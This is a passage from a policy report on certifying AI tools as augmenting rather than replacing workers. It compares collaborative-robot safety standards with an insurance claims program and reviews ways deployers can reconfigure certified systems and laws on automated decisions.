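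The guidelines also provide a standard sentence for reporting a result, which makes vague claims harder. For the claims program, it might read: "Among examiners with at least a year's experience of motor claims, access to version 3 for six months raised correct decisions by 8 per 100 (95% confidence interval 3 to 13), compared with examiners using their usual tools." A buyer with new staff, medical claims or version 4 could see that the trial did not cover them. A seller who cannot fill in the sentence has not tested the claim. However, as the guidelines' authors acknowledge, nobody has yet checked whether following the guidelines produces better trials.

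## What collaborative robot standards certify

Robot makers also use a marketing term, "cobot" or collaborative robot, for a robot meant to work close to people without a fence. Safety experts have had to decide how much of that a manufacturer can promise before the robot is installed.

### What a cobot was sold as

Michael Peshkin and Edward Colgate, engineers at Northwestern University, developed the cobot with General Motors in the mid-1990s, after working on one of its truck assembly lines themselves. Van (1996) described it in the *Chicago Tribune* as a machine designed to help workers rather than replace them. It would hold a heavy part, such as a door, and roll on wheels that a computer steered to line the part up as it neared the truck. It had no drive motor, so the worker had to push it. In an interview for *Domo Arigato, Mr. Coboto* (Sternbergh, 1997), Colgate said that cobots could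 work safely with people and that "you'll never see them replacing people".

Both claims depended on the machine having no motor. A machine that cannot move by itself is unlikely to crush anyone and cannot do the job alone. The arms that companies later sold as cobots do have motors and can repeat a task all day without anyone pushing them.

The second claim persisted anyway. The Chicago Tribune's *New 'cobots' don't replace manufacturing workers, they help them* (2018) described a cobot that Kay Manufacturing, a car parts maker, was training to inspect parts for defects, a task its machine operators had been doing. At another Kay plant, a cobot took over packing from the operators, which saved the company an estimated $150,000 a year, according to the Dayton Daily News' *Manufacturers adopt robots that help human workers, not replace them*. The operators could spend more time changing tools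 and measuring parts, and they earned bonuses as productivity rose. The cobot automated packing and may well have made the operators better at the rest of their job, but neither effect follows from its being a cobot.

### Limits on contact for each part of the body

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes the main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. Its 2011 edition defined "collaborative operation" as a state in which a purpose-built robot system and an operator work in a shared space. That definition already described a situation, not a type of robot. Five years later ISO added a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, with more detailed guidance. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), to give it its title, covers four ways of working:

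- **Monitored stop.** The robot stands still while a person is in the shared space.
- **Hand guiding.** The person leads the arm by hand.
- **Speed and separation monitoring.** Sensors track the distance to the person, and the robot slows or stops as it shrinks.
- **Power and force limiting.** The robot may touch the person, but not hard enough to exceed a limit.

For the fourth, ISO set limits on force and pressure for each region of the body. The force limit is 140 newtons for the hand, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and 130 newtons for the forehead, according to the values reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023). These limits apply to sustained force, as when a robot traps a hand. The hand's limit doubles to 280 newtons for a knock of less than half a second.

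Integrators, the firms that build robots into production lines, have to turn a force limit into a speed limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the derivation. It treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring represents the soft tissue of the hand. The energy that goes into the spring must not exceed what it holds at the force limit:

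½μ*v*² ≤ *F*²/2*k*, so *v* ≤ *F*/√(μ*k*)

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *F* the force limit and *k* the stiffness of the hand, 75,000 newtons per metre. μ combines the effective masses of the robot and the hand, *m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ:

μ = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)

ISO gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kg can move at up to 1.36 metres per second if the hand is free to recoil. If the hand is resting against a table and cannot recoil, its mass is in effect infinite, so the reduced mass μ rises to 10 kg and the top speed falls to 0.32 metres per second. The speed limit therefore depends on the hand's surroundings as well as on the arm. It also depends on the load, since a 5 kg workpiece adds to the arm's effective mass and would cut the lower limit to 0.26 metres per second.

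The limits are partly a convention. Many come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. But *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) considers most of the published values preliminary, because they rest on unverified data from earlier literature. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, pain began below ISO's limits and became unbearable only above them. Like ISO/TS 15066, that study summarised its measurements by the third quartile, the value that three-quarters of them do not exceed. A limit set this way is at or above the point where pain begins for most people.

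The German accident insurers' association (DGUV) says in *Medical/biomechanical requirements* that the permitted strain corresponds to either the start of pain or the start of injury, such as a minor bruise, depending on the risk assessment. ISO wrote in 2016 that it expected the values to change in later editions, but it kept them unchanged in the 2025 edition, in a non-binding annex that gives guidance. Integrators can still use the limits because everyone measures against the same ones.

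### Why ISO dropped the word

ISO published the revised ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, in February 2025. The introduction to Part 1 avoids the term "collaborative robot" and explains that "only the application can be developed, verified and validated as a collaborative application". An application includes the robot and its tool, the workpieces, the task program and any supporting machinery. According to the definition quoted by IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, an application is collaborative if it "contains one or more collaborative tasks".

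Suppose a bakery uses a robot arm with a soft gripper to put loaves into boxes, then replaces the gripper with a blade to slice the loaves. If the gripper's pad presses on a worker's hand over an area of 5 cm², a force of 140 newtons produces a pressure of 28 newtons per cm². If the blade's edge is 0.1 mm wide and touches the hand along 5 cm, the area is 0.05 cm² and the same force produces 2,800 newtons per cm². The arm would now cut the worker, even though its motors, sensors and force limit haven't changed.

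IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, explains that the pressure limits exist for contacts like this one, while the force limits usually matter for broad or padded surfaces. Slowing the arm would not be enough, because ISO/TS 15066 tells integrators to avoid sharp contact in all cases. The bakery could still have a collaborative application if it installed sensors that stopped the arm before anyone could reach the blade. Whether the arm is safe therefore depends on its tool and safeguards.

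Zanella and colleagues say the old term was risky in practice because people who believe cobots are safe by design may not take adequate precautions. Nelson Shea (2025) writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the revision mostly states what careful readers could already infer from the 2011 edition. The definition of collaborative operation supports this view, but the title of ISO's 2016 specification could have misled less careful readers.

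### Who tests what

Part 1 treats the robot as "partly completed machinery" and requires its manufacturer to measure its stopping time and distance and, for one of two classes of robot, the maximum force it can exert. The manufacturer must also provide safety functions, such as a monitored speed limit. Nelson Shea counts more than 20 of these, up from just a few in 2011. Part 1 also covers "capabilities for collaborative applications", including hand guiding and force limiting.

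Part 2 covers the finished installation, and BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is the identical British edition. The integrator assesses the risks of the particular application, including contact between moving parts and the operator. The integrator then sets the safety functions, checks those settings and the contact limits, and gives the user a handbook that states the intended use. Whoever does the integration takes on these duties, including a factory that buys an arm and installs it itself, as Nelson Shea points out.

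Universal Robots, a Danish company and one of the leading cobot makers, is an example of how the two parts work together. Its *Safety FAQ* states that an outside body has certified its arms to Part 1 and that they meet the 2011 edition's requirements for force limiting. In the same answer, the company reminds customers that they need a risk assessment of the complete application. The certificate covers what the arm is able to do, so a factory can still use a certified arm dangerously.

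An integrator often sells the installation it validates, so its validation does not count as a certificate in the sense used here unless someone independent confirms it.

### What a change costs

Because the application includes the tool, the workpiece and the program, changing any of them can invalidate earlier force measurements. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, tested whether integrators could calculate the new forces instead of measuring them again. They had four commercial arms strike a measuring device at speeds that should have produced 280 newtons on a trapped hand. The readings ranged from 228 to 427 newtons. The arm with the highest reading produced 292 newtons at the same speed when it struck further from the centre of its working area.

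Integrators therefore have to measure, and to do so again whenever the cell changes. Finding a safe speed took Kirschner and colleagues about 52 minutes for one contact point and one body part. With three contact points and two body parts, that comes to more than five hours, and they estimate that even a minor adjustment could stop a cell for a working day. They call this uneconomical for factories that want to rearrange their robots often. Their remedy is a map of each robot's contact forces, measured in advance, which would give integrators a good first guess at the speed and so reduce the number of trials. (Agarwal and colleagues' method of measuring people's responses to an AI once and reusing them has a similar purpose.)

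According to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, the US adopted both parts in its own standard, R15.06-2025, which likewise replaces "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". Van der Hoeven (2025) reports in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that Canada was preparing to publish the same material. The US also added a Part 3 for users of robot cells because ISO's standards do not address them, according to the trade magazine ISHN. Part 3 matters for the comparison with AI because the employer decides from day to day how people work beside the machine.

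### How the industry reacted

Companies that had sold "collaborative robots" welcomed the removal of the term. Nelson Shea, who both works for Universal Robots and led the ISO working group behind the revision, called it "a pivotal moment for industrial robotics" in The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Rosanne Jessop of Pilz, which makes safety equipment, told Packaging News that "a collaborative robot does not exist", because a factory can put the same robot in a fenced cell or in the open. John Jakomin of Slip Robotics called the change an "overdue correction" in Manufacturing Dive.

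None of them had much to lose. Pilz sells the safeguards that go around robots, and a robot maker is better off if customers understand that someone else is responsible for the finished installation. The word itself is still in use, and although ISO can decline to use it, ISO has no power over advertisements. The vice-chair of the US drafting subcommittee is senior manager for collaborative robotics at Yaskawa Motoman, a robot maker, and according to the Manufacturing Dive article, the industry shipped nearly 150,000 cobots in 2025.

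### How far the comparison with AI holds

An instrument can measure contact force directly. The device that Kirschner and colleagues used imitates the body with a spring and a damper, and ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) specifies standard instruments and methods. To measure an augmentation gain, however, the tester has to estimate what the examiners would have decided without the claims program.

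That makes repeat tests take far more time. Even the smallest trial of the claims program considered earlier, with about 25 examiners in each group, would take about 670 hours of the examiners' time. That is over 100 times as long as the robot measurements that Kirschner and colleagues consider uneconomical. A test of skill preservation would also take months.

Robot safety has an agreed limit on harm, but nobody has agreed how many more claims must be decided correctly to count as augmentation, what share of examiners must benefit, or how much lost skill is tolerable. A committee could choose figures and revise them later, as ISO did with its pain limits. Choosing them would be harder, though, because employers and workers both want fewer injuries, whereas an insurer may be content for its examiners to lose a skill they would like to keep.

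A limit on harm also lets an integrator who is unsure be cautious by slowing the robot down. Zanella and colleagues note that a robot would trivially meet the safety requirements if it stayed switched off. An AI that stays switched off, however, has an augmentation gain of zero, and a cautious insurer has no setting to turn down that would ensure the program helps.

ISO 10218 covers workplaces where only working adults are present, and working beside a robot for a year does not make a worker's hand more fragile. But examiners learn and forget, so a deployment could stop augmenting them even if nobody changed the software.

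The comparison fails on jobs, because "collaborative" in ISO's sense means safe to work near. A factory could dismiss nine of its ten packers, leave the tenth working among nine robot arms, and still have a valid collaborative application. ISO developed tests for the first of the two claims Colgate made in 1997, but never attempted to do so for the second. The robot standards deal with pain and bruises, so they give developers no precedent for certifying AI as "human-complementing".

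### What an AI standard could borrow

ISO's most useful decision was to test the robot arm together with its tool and table, which mattered as much as the arm. It could do this without settling whether collaboration is a relation or a disposition. The equivalent for AI is to certify each deployment. The hurried insurance office and the unhurried one would need separate tests, even though they use the same program.

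The division of labour carries over too:

| | Robot | Claims program |
|---|---|---|
| The maker supplies | Stopping distances, maximum force, safety functions | Accuracy alone on each type of claim, reliability of its confidence ratings, errors that are new since the last version |
| Whoever installs it tests | Contact forces with the actual tool, workpiece and layout | Augmentation gain and unassisted performance of the actual examiners at their normal workload |
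| The user receives | A handbook with the intended use and settings | A statement of the tasks, staff and workload that the test covered |

An insurer that connected a general-purpose model to its own claim files would be like a factory that installs its own robot arm. It could not rely on the developer's test results alone, because it built the application itself. It would also need a rule for which later changes require a new test, and software changes more often than robot tools do.

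Certification of the maker's product would be less useful for AI, however. A certified force limiter reduces the force of a blow in any factory that sets it correctly, so the certificate is useful to a buyer before installation. No feature of an AI system has such a dependable effect. A developer could have an outside body certify that its program can hide each recommendation until the examiner has recorded a view, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether that helps. Until those conflicts are resolved, far more of the evidence has to come from the workplace, where it is most expensive to collect.

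## How a deployer can change a system after certification

Reconfiguration means changing a system's settings, model or workflow so that it does something else under the same name. For example, an insurer can change what a claims program does by editing one number on a settings page. That edit can change the program as much as fitting a blade to a robot arm changes a factory's installation, but it is less visible.

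Suppose an independent tester has certified the claims program in one office and left. The examiners there have at least a year's experience, and each decides 200 claims in an eight-hour day. The program recommends "pay" or "refuse" on every claim and leaves the decision field blank. As in the earlier example, examiners working alone get 80 claims in 100 right, the program alone gets 85, and examiners using the program get 88.

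### Settings, caseload and staff

The program gives each recommendation a confidence score, and the insurer can let it pay every claim above a chosen threshold without an examiner. If 70 of every 100 claims clear the threshold, the examiner decides only the other 30. The insurer has then automated most of the decisions, although the examiner's screen looks the same as before.

Accuracy may not fall. If the program's 15 errors and the examiner's nine overrulings all lie among the 30 less certain claims, the office still gets 88 in 100 right, and a retest of the whole office would show nothing wrong. A retest of only the claims that examiners still see would show an improvement. On those 30, the program alone gets 15 right and the examiner gets 18, so the complementarity gain has risen from 3 percentage points to 10, even though no claim is decided better than before.

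The insurer can raise the caseload without changing the software. If it increases the load from 200 to 600 claims a day, the time per claim falls from 2.4 minutes to 48 seconds. An examiner can read the recommendation in that time but not much of the file. An examiner who stops overruling the program will score 85, the same as the program alone.

One of these changes can also hide the other. If 600 claims arrive for each examiner and the program pays 70% of them by itself, 180 remain, and the examiner has 2 minutes 40 seconds for each, which is longer than in the certified office. The office would still meet a certificate that set only a minimum time per claim, so the certificate also has to set the share of claims that a person decides.

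Workloads can grow this way without a manager setting a quota. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In response, employees have built tools to keep track of the agents, and they monitor the flow of work instead of reading each item. Anthropic sells these agents and uses them more than almost any other company, so few offices are likely to be in this position yet.

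The insurer can also have the program fill in its recommendation, so that an examiner can accept it with one key but has to open a menu and type a reason to disagree. Suppose examiners then overrule the program in three cases out of 100 instead of nine, and are right in two of them and wrong in one. The office's score drops from 88 to 86. An auditor might notice that examiners now accept 97% of recommendations instead of 91%, but a high acceptance rate is weak evidence on its own, because the rate should also rise when the program improves. If the program made only four errors in 100, a perfect examiner would accept 96% of its recommendations.

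A change of staff can raise the certified figure while lowering the office's performance. In the earlier example, the weaker half of the examiners copied the program, the stronger half ignored it, and the average augmentation gain was 7.5. If the insurer replaces the stronger examiners with newcomers like the weaker ones, the gain doubles to 15, but the office's score falls from 87.5 to 85 and no one is left to correct the program.

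New staff may also delegate more. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work through a task with it, and much less likely to hand the task over. The company acknowledges that early adopters may differ from later users in other ways, and experience with a chatbot may not have the same effect as experience with insurance claims.

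The developer can also change the system by releasing a new version. An upgrade can end complementarity, as described earlier, and it can move claims past the threshold even if nobody has edited the threshold. If the new version is confident more often, the program pays more claims by itself. In the fact-checking example from Agarwal and colleagues, the newer model cut the share of statements best left to people by about two-thirds.

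### One family of models, used in both ways

An insurer whose examiners put questions to a chatbot can instead connect the same model to its claims software through a programming interface (API). It can also give the files to an agent, a program in which the model carries out a series of steps by itself. The Anthropic Economic Index is useful here because it covers both chat and API use of one family of models. To compile it, Anthropic has Claude sort a sample of conversations into five types:

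| Type | What the user does | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Gives Claude a task, with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Has Claude do the task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through the task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

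A feedback loop is hard to distinguish from task iteration. In the index's June edition, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Anthropic classifies this as a feedback loop, and therefore as automation, but it could easily be classified as task iteration.

On Claude.ai, the chat product, 52% of conversations in November 2025 were augmentation, 45% were automation, and the rest fitted none of the types. By February 2026, augmentation had risen to 53%, according to the trade publication PPC Land, and automation had fallen to 44%, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). There has been no steady trend, since automation rose from 41% in January 2025 to 49% that August before falling back.

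In November 2025, about three-quarters of the API records were automation, and 64% were directive, compared with 32% on Claude.ai. In the March edition, Anthropic reports that automation through the API had "decreased sharply" by February, but gives no figure in the main text.

PPC Land attributes the fall to how workflows are classified. That is plausible, because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, splits a job into many small API calls and the index labels each call as a separate task. Over the same period, coding was moving from chat to what Anthropic calls more automated workflows. A regulator who watched only the percentage could have concluded that people were becoming more involved.

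The June edition has better evidence that the route matters, because it compares the same kinds of output across products. Anthropic rated, from 1 to 5, how much decision-making people left to Claude. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, people left more to it in Claude Code than in chat or in Cowork, the company's agent for office work. The average difference was 0.37 points, and about two-thirds of it came from people delegating more of the same tasks. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but one instruction in Claude Code.

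Claude Code users choose the most capable models more often, but that does not explain the whole gap. Among sessions that used Sonnet, a mid-range model, the difference was still 0.26 points. People chose which product to use, so differences between users may explain some of the remaining gap. A certificate that called Sonnet "augmenting" would still have covered both ways of working.

Such logs would be a poor way for a certifier to check how an insurer uses a model, because an API record contains one request and one reply, with nothing to link it to earlier exchanges or to what happened next. If a claims program sends the model a file and gets back "refuse", the record is the same whether an examiner then spends 16 minutes on the claim or the insurer sends out the refusal without anyone reading it. The index would probably class both as directive use, and so count the certified office's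 use as automation.

Chat logs have the opposite gap, since they don't show what users do with a reply afterward. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), which introduced the classification, notes that users may edit Claude's reply outside the chat window, which would make the true share of augmentation higher than measured. They may also paste the reply into a letter without reading it. Small changes in the shares are hard to interpret, because Anthropic switched to a newer model for classifying chats between August and November 2025. Anthropic says such switches usually have modest effects, but the shares moved by only four or five points.

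Usage logs also cannot show whether people make better decisions or keep their skills. Anthropic linked the logs of about 9,700 users to a survey in which 68% said they learned more with AI. Those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that these are self-assessments and do not rule out skill erosion. The Turkish students who practised with a chatbot, for example, did not notice that they had learned less.

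### When the law treats a change as a new system

The European Union's AI Act places most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, on the "provider", usually the developer. Under Article 25, a deployer takes over those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The same applies if a deployer makes another system high-risk by changing its purpose, for example by setting up a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

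Under the Act, a modification is substantial if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or changes its intended purpose. Suppose a company buys a program that ranks job applications for recruiters to read, then sets it to reject the bottom 70% automatically. If the developer assessed the program only as an aid to recruiters, the company has probably become the provider and must have the altered system assessed again. The original developer then has to cooperate and supply the necessary information.

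But switching on automatic rejection is not a substantial modification if the developer's assessment already covered it as an optional setting. Developers can therefore prevent this part of Article 25 from applying to their customers by assessing a wide range of settings at the start. That is reasonable as a safety rule, since someone has at least examined those settings. It is a serious gap for an augmentation claim, because the same assessment would cover both a program that helps recruiters and one that replaces them.

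A heavier caseload is even harder to bring under Article 25, because it does not alter the AI system. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies. A provider could therefore write a maximum caseload into its instructions, which deployers of high-risk systems have to follow, but it would have little commercial reason to do so.

Article 25 probably would not apply to the claims program, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not decisions on whether to pay a motor claim. Even where the article applies, it does not lead to a certificate in the sense used here. Providers of recruitment systems normally assess their own systems for matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, and no one has to find out whether recruiters choose better with the program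 than without it.

US medical device law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve changes to a device in advance. A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. In its guidance for AI, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe each planned modification, set out how it will develop, test and release it, and assess the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

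A certifier could adapt this to the claims program. The plan might allow a new version to keep the certificate if it passes these tests:

- The program's solo accuracy does not fall on any type of claim.
- At least 95% of the claims that the old version got right are still right.
- A trial with examiners finds an augmentation gain of at least five claims in 100.

The developer can run the first two on past claims without involving any examiners. The trial is expensive, so the plan could reserve it for larger updates, such as any that changes more than a tenth of the program's recommendations. The certifier would then be accepting a known and limited risk on smaller updates.

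However, an FDA plan binds the manufacturer, and the deployer makes many of the changes described above. A hospital that gives its radiologists twice as many scans to read has not modified the device. The insurer would therefore have to be a party to the plan, which could set a range for the caseload and for the share of claims that go to an examiner. The insurer would also need a reason to comply. The FDA can take a manufacturer to court for selling a device with unauthorised changes, while a private certifier can do little more than withdraw its certificate.

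### Locks, signatures and logs

Any technical restriction has a drawback, because companies often get the most from AI through reconfiguration. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. A certificate that froze the workflow could rule out the changes that would help examiners most.

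The simplest restriction is for the developer to lock the settings by shipping a version with no control for automatic approval and no option to fill in the answer. This stops a manager from changing them casually, but a determined insurer could still run a small script that presses "accept" on every claim. Locked settings also inconvenience honest users. After a storm, an insurer might reasonably want to pay thousands of small claims for broken windows at once, and an examiner with poor eyesight might need a different screen layout.

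A deployer can still change a signed configuration, but the change can be detected. The certifier lists the model version, the threshold, the screen layout and the standing instructions to the model in a file. A mathematical function turns the file into a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character. The certifier signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Each time the program starts, it computes the hash of its current configuration and displays the certificate only if that hash matches the signed one.

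In this method the program checks itself, so someone who controls the computer can tamper with the check. Some processors make cheating much harder through remote attestation, in which a protected part of the chip reports which software the processor has loaded. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the insurer's file may contain only the model's name. Researchers planning a cybersecurity trial found that a model can change under the same name, so the developer would have to attest to the version as well. Every small repair to a listed item also needs a new signature, which could tempt users to put off security fixes.

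Auditors can catch more by inspecting logs, because logs record how people use the program. For each claim, the log would hold the program's version and recommendation, the times when an examiner opened and closed the file, and the final decision. An auditor could then see that examiners were spending 48 seconds on a claim, or that most claims had never reached an examiner. A random sample of 1,000 entries would let the auditor estimate the share of automatic approvals to within about 3 percentage points. If each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, and the auditor holds a copy of the latest hash, the auditor can detect whether anyone has deleted or rewritten an entry.

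An auditor cannot tell from the log whether an examiner was reading the file or only had it open. The log also records each examiner's work minute by minute, which is close to the invasive surveillance that Partnership on AI warned about. The insurer could use it to discipline slow examiners, and so push them towards accepting every recommendation. A union could reasonably insist that the auditor receive the entries without names and that managers not see them.

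The table compares these methods with a rule that the certificate expires when the model changes.

| Change | Locked settings | Signed configuration | Open logs | Expiry on update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | Prevent it, unless someone uses a script | Reveals it, unless someone uses a script | Reveal it | No effect |
| Pre-selected answer | Prevent it | Reveals it | Suggest it, if overrulings fall | No effect |
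| Heavier caseload | No effect | No effect | Reveal it | No effect |
| Less expert users | No effect | No effect | Reveal it only if they record experience | No effect |
| New model version | Prevent it if the version is locked too | Reveals it if the version is attested | Reveal it if they record the true version | Ends the certificate |
| Switch to an agent or API | No effect if it is a separate product | No effect if it is a separate product | Suggest it, if fewer claims appear | No effect if it is a separate product |

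The last row describes an easy way around all four. The insurer leaves the certified program installed and its settings unchanged, but sends most claims to an agent it has built on the API. An auditor could detect this only by comparing the number of claims in the program's log with the number the insurer settled, so the auditor needs access to the insurer's accounts as well as the log.

Licence terms can forbid every change in the table, including a heavier caseload, but someone still has to detect the changes. The terms are useful mainly because they can give an auditor the right to enter the office and set a penalty. The developer is a poor enforcer, since it would have to punish its own customer for using the product more. A contract that let the certifier or the examiners' union enforce the terms would be stronger, though some insurers would buy a rival program to avoid signing one.

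Making a certificate expire whenever the system is updated is a strict rule, but impractical if taken literally. If the developer releases a version every month and a trial lasts six months, every certificate will have expired before the tester can issue it. An insurer might also keep an old version just to keep the label. With the improved model described earlier, keeping the old version would mean getting 88 claims in 100 right instead of 93. A grace period combined with a change control plan would avoid the worst of these problems.

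Most of these controls do not apply to open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so an insurer can download a model and run it on its own computers. The insurer can then retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, remove any lock and keep no logs. The developer of a closed model can cut off a customer's access, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw downloaded copies and usually cannot tell when someone has broken the licence.

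An insurer can still get a certificate for an office that uses an open-weight model. It can prove more easily which version it is running, because anyone can compute the downloaded file's hash and compare it with the published one, and the model cannot change until the insurer replaces it. But the certifier depends on the insurer's cooperation, since it has no developer to ask for records or enforcement. The legal duty in Article 25 applies regardless, because it falls on whoever modifies a high-risk system, wherever the weights came from.

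## Rules that depend on whether a person decides, and relabelling under them

An insurer can also relabel its claims program, which means changing what the program is called, for example to "decision support", without changing what it does. The name matters because several laws put heavy duties on companies whose software makes decisions about people, and few or none on companies whose software helps a person decide. These laws mostly protect job applicants, borrowers and patients, so none of them requires an augmentation gain.

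Some of the rules depend on whether a person took part in the decision, and others depend on whether the software influenced it. A program that makes examiners better has to change some of their decisions. In the earlier example, the examiner's score rose from 80 to 88, so the program changed at least eight decisions in 100. A rule about influence should therefore cover that program, even though a rule about participation could exempt it.

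### Credit scores in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. Read literally, the article would let a company avoid the rule by having an employee click to approve each automated decision.

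The EU's Court of Justice closed part of that gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a person the court calls OQ, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only sent information to lenders, who made the decisions. The court held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

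Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, gives two main reasons for the ruling. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", so the score effectively decided the outcome. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic, but if only the bank's final step counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide that information and the bank would not have it.

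According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, the judgment extends Article 22 to companies that only supply a score and treats the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A company therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by describing its score as information for lenders.

However, the judgment gives no figure for "strongly", and its evidence is weaker than it looks, because a careful loan officer would also refuse nearly everyone with a low score if the score were accurate. The case concerned a score that one company sold to another, so the judges did not have to decide whether an insurer's own program makes the decision when the insurer's examiners draw strongly on it, although their reasoning suggests that it does.

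### Job applicants in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or classifies candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers who use such software must have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates. But the law applies only if the employer uses the output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions.

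The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. It applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. If an employer gives a program's score half the weight and an interview the other half, the score does not outweigh the interview, so the law probably does not apply. If the score counts for 34% and two interviews for 33% each, the law does apply, even though the score carries less weight than in the first case.

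Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets the definition. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found bias audits from 18 of them, about 5%, and the required notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such software and others may have concluded that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell why an audit or notice is missing.

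The city did little better. When the New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement in December 2025, the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). According to the Comptroller's announcement, as reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has committed to most of the recommendations. Better enforcement should catch employers who ignore the law, but not those who use the 50-50 weighting.

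### California and Colorado

Two US states will apply new rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, and they have drawn the line in different places.

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| The rules apply if | The output replaces a human decision, with no human involvement | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| A competent person reviews each output | The rules do not apply | The rules may still apply |
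| Insurance claims | Not covered | Covered |

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) summarises California's three-part test for human involvement: a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The test is close to this report's definition of automation, under which no person decides each case. A hiring program that improved recruiters' decisions would fall outside California's rules if the recruiters met the test.

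Colorado's law would cover the same program. The state passed a broad AI act in 2024 but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has to explain the software's role and, where commercially reasonable, offer "meaningful human review". A developer who advertises to Colorado employers that a program makes recruiters more accurate would have trouble arguing that it is exempt because it doesn't influence whom they hire. An augmentation certificate would be good evidence against that argument.

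The claims program shows that applying a simple definition can depend on many conditions. Claims adjudication is on the act's list, and the state's draft rules give the example of a program refusing a home insurance claim. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that an insurer already subject to Colorado's separate insurance law on algorithms generally counts as complying with the act.

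It is also uncertain when the state will enforce the act. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, and a federal court ordered the state not to enforce that act or its replacement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Enforcement was still suspended on 8 October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets out two possible standards for what it means to "materially influence" a decision. Under both, officials would presume influence if the decision-maker saw an output about the person and reached a decision consistent with it. The deployer could then try to prove otherwise.

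The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The examiner and the claims program, working separately, agreed on 75 of 100 claims, so officials would presume influence in at least those 75 even if the recommendation had changed nothing. But the presumption only determines who must produce the evidence, and the deployer has the records.

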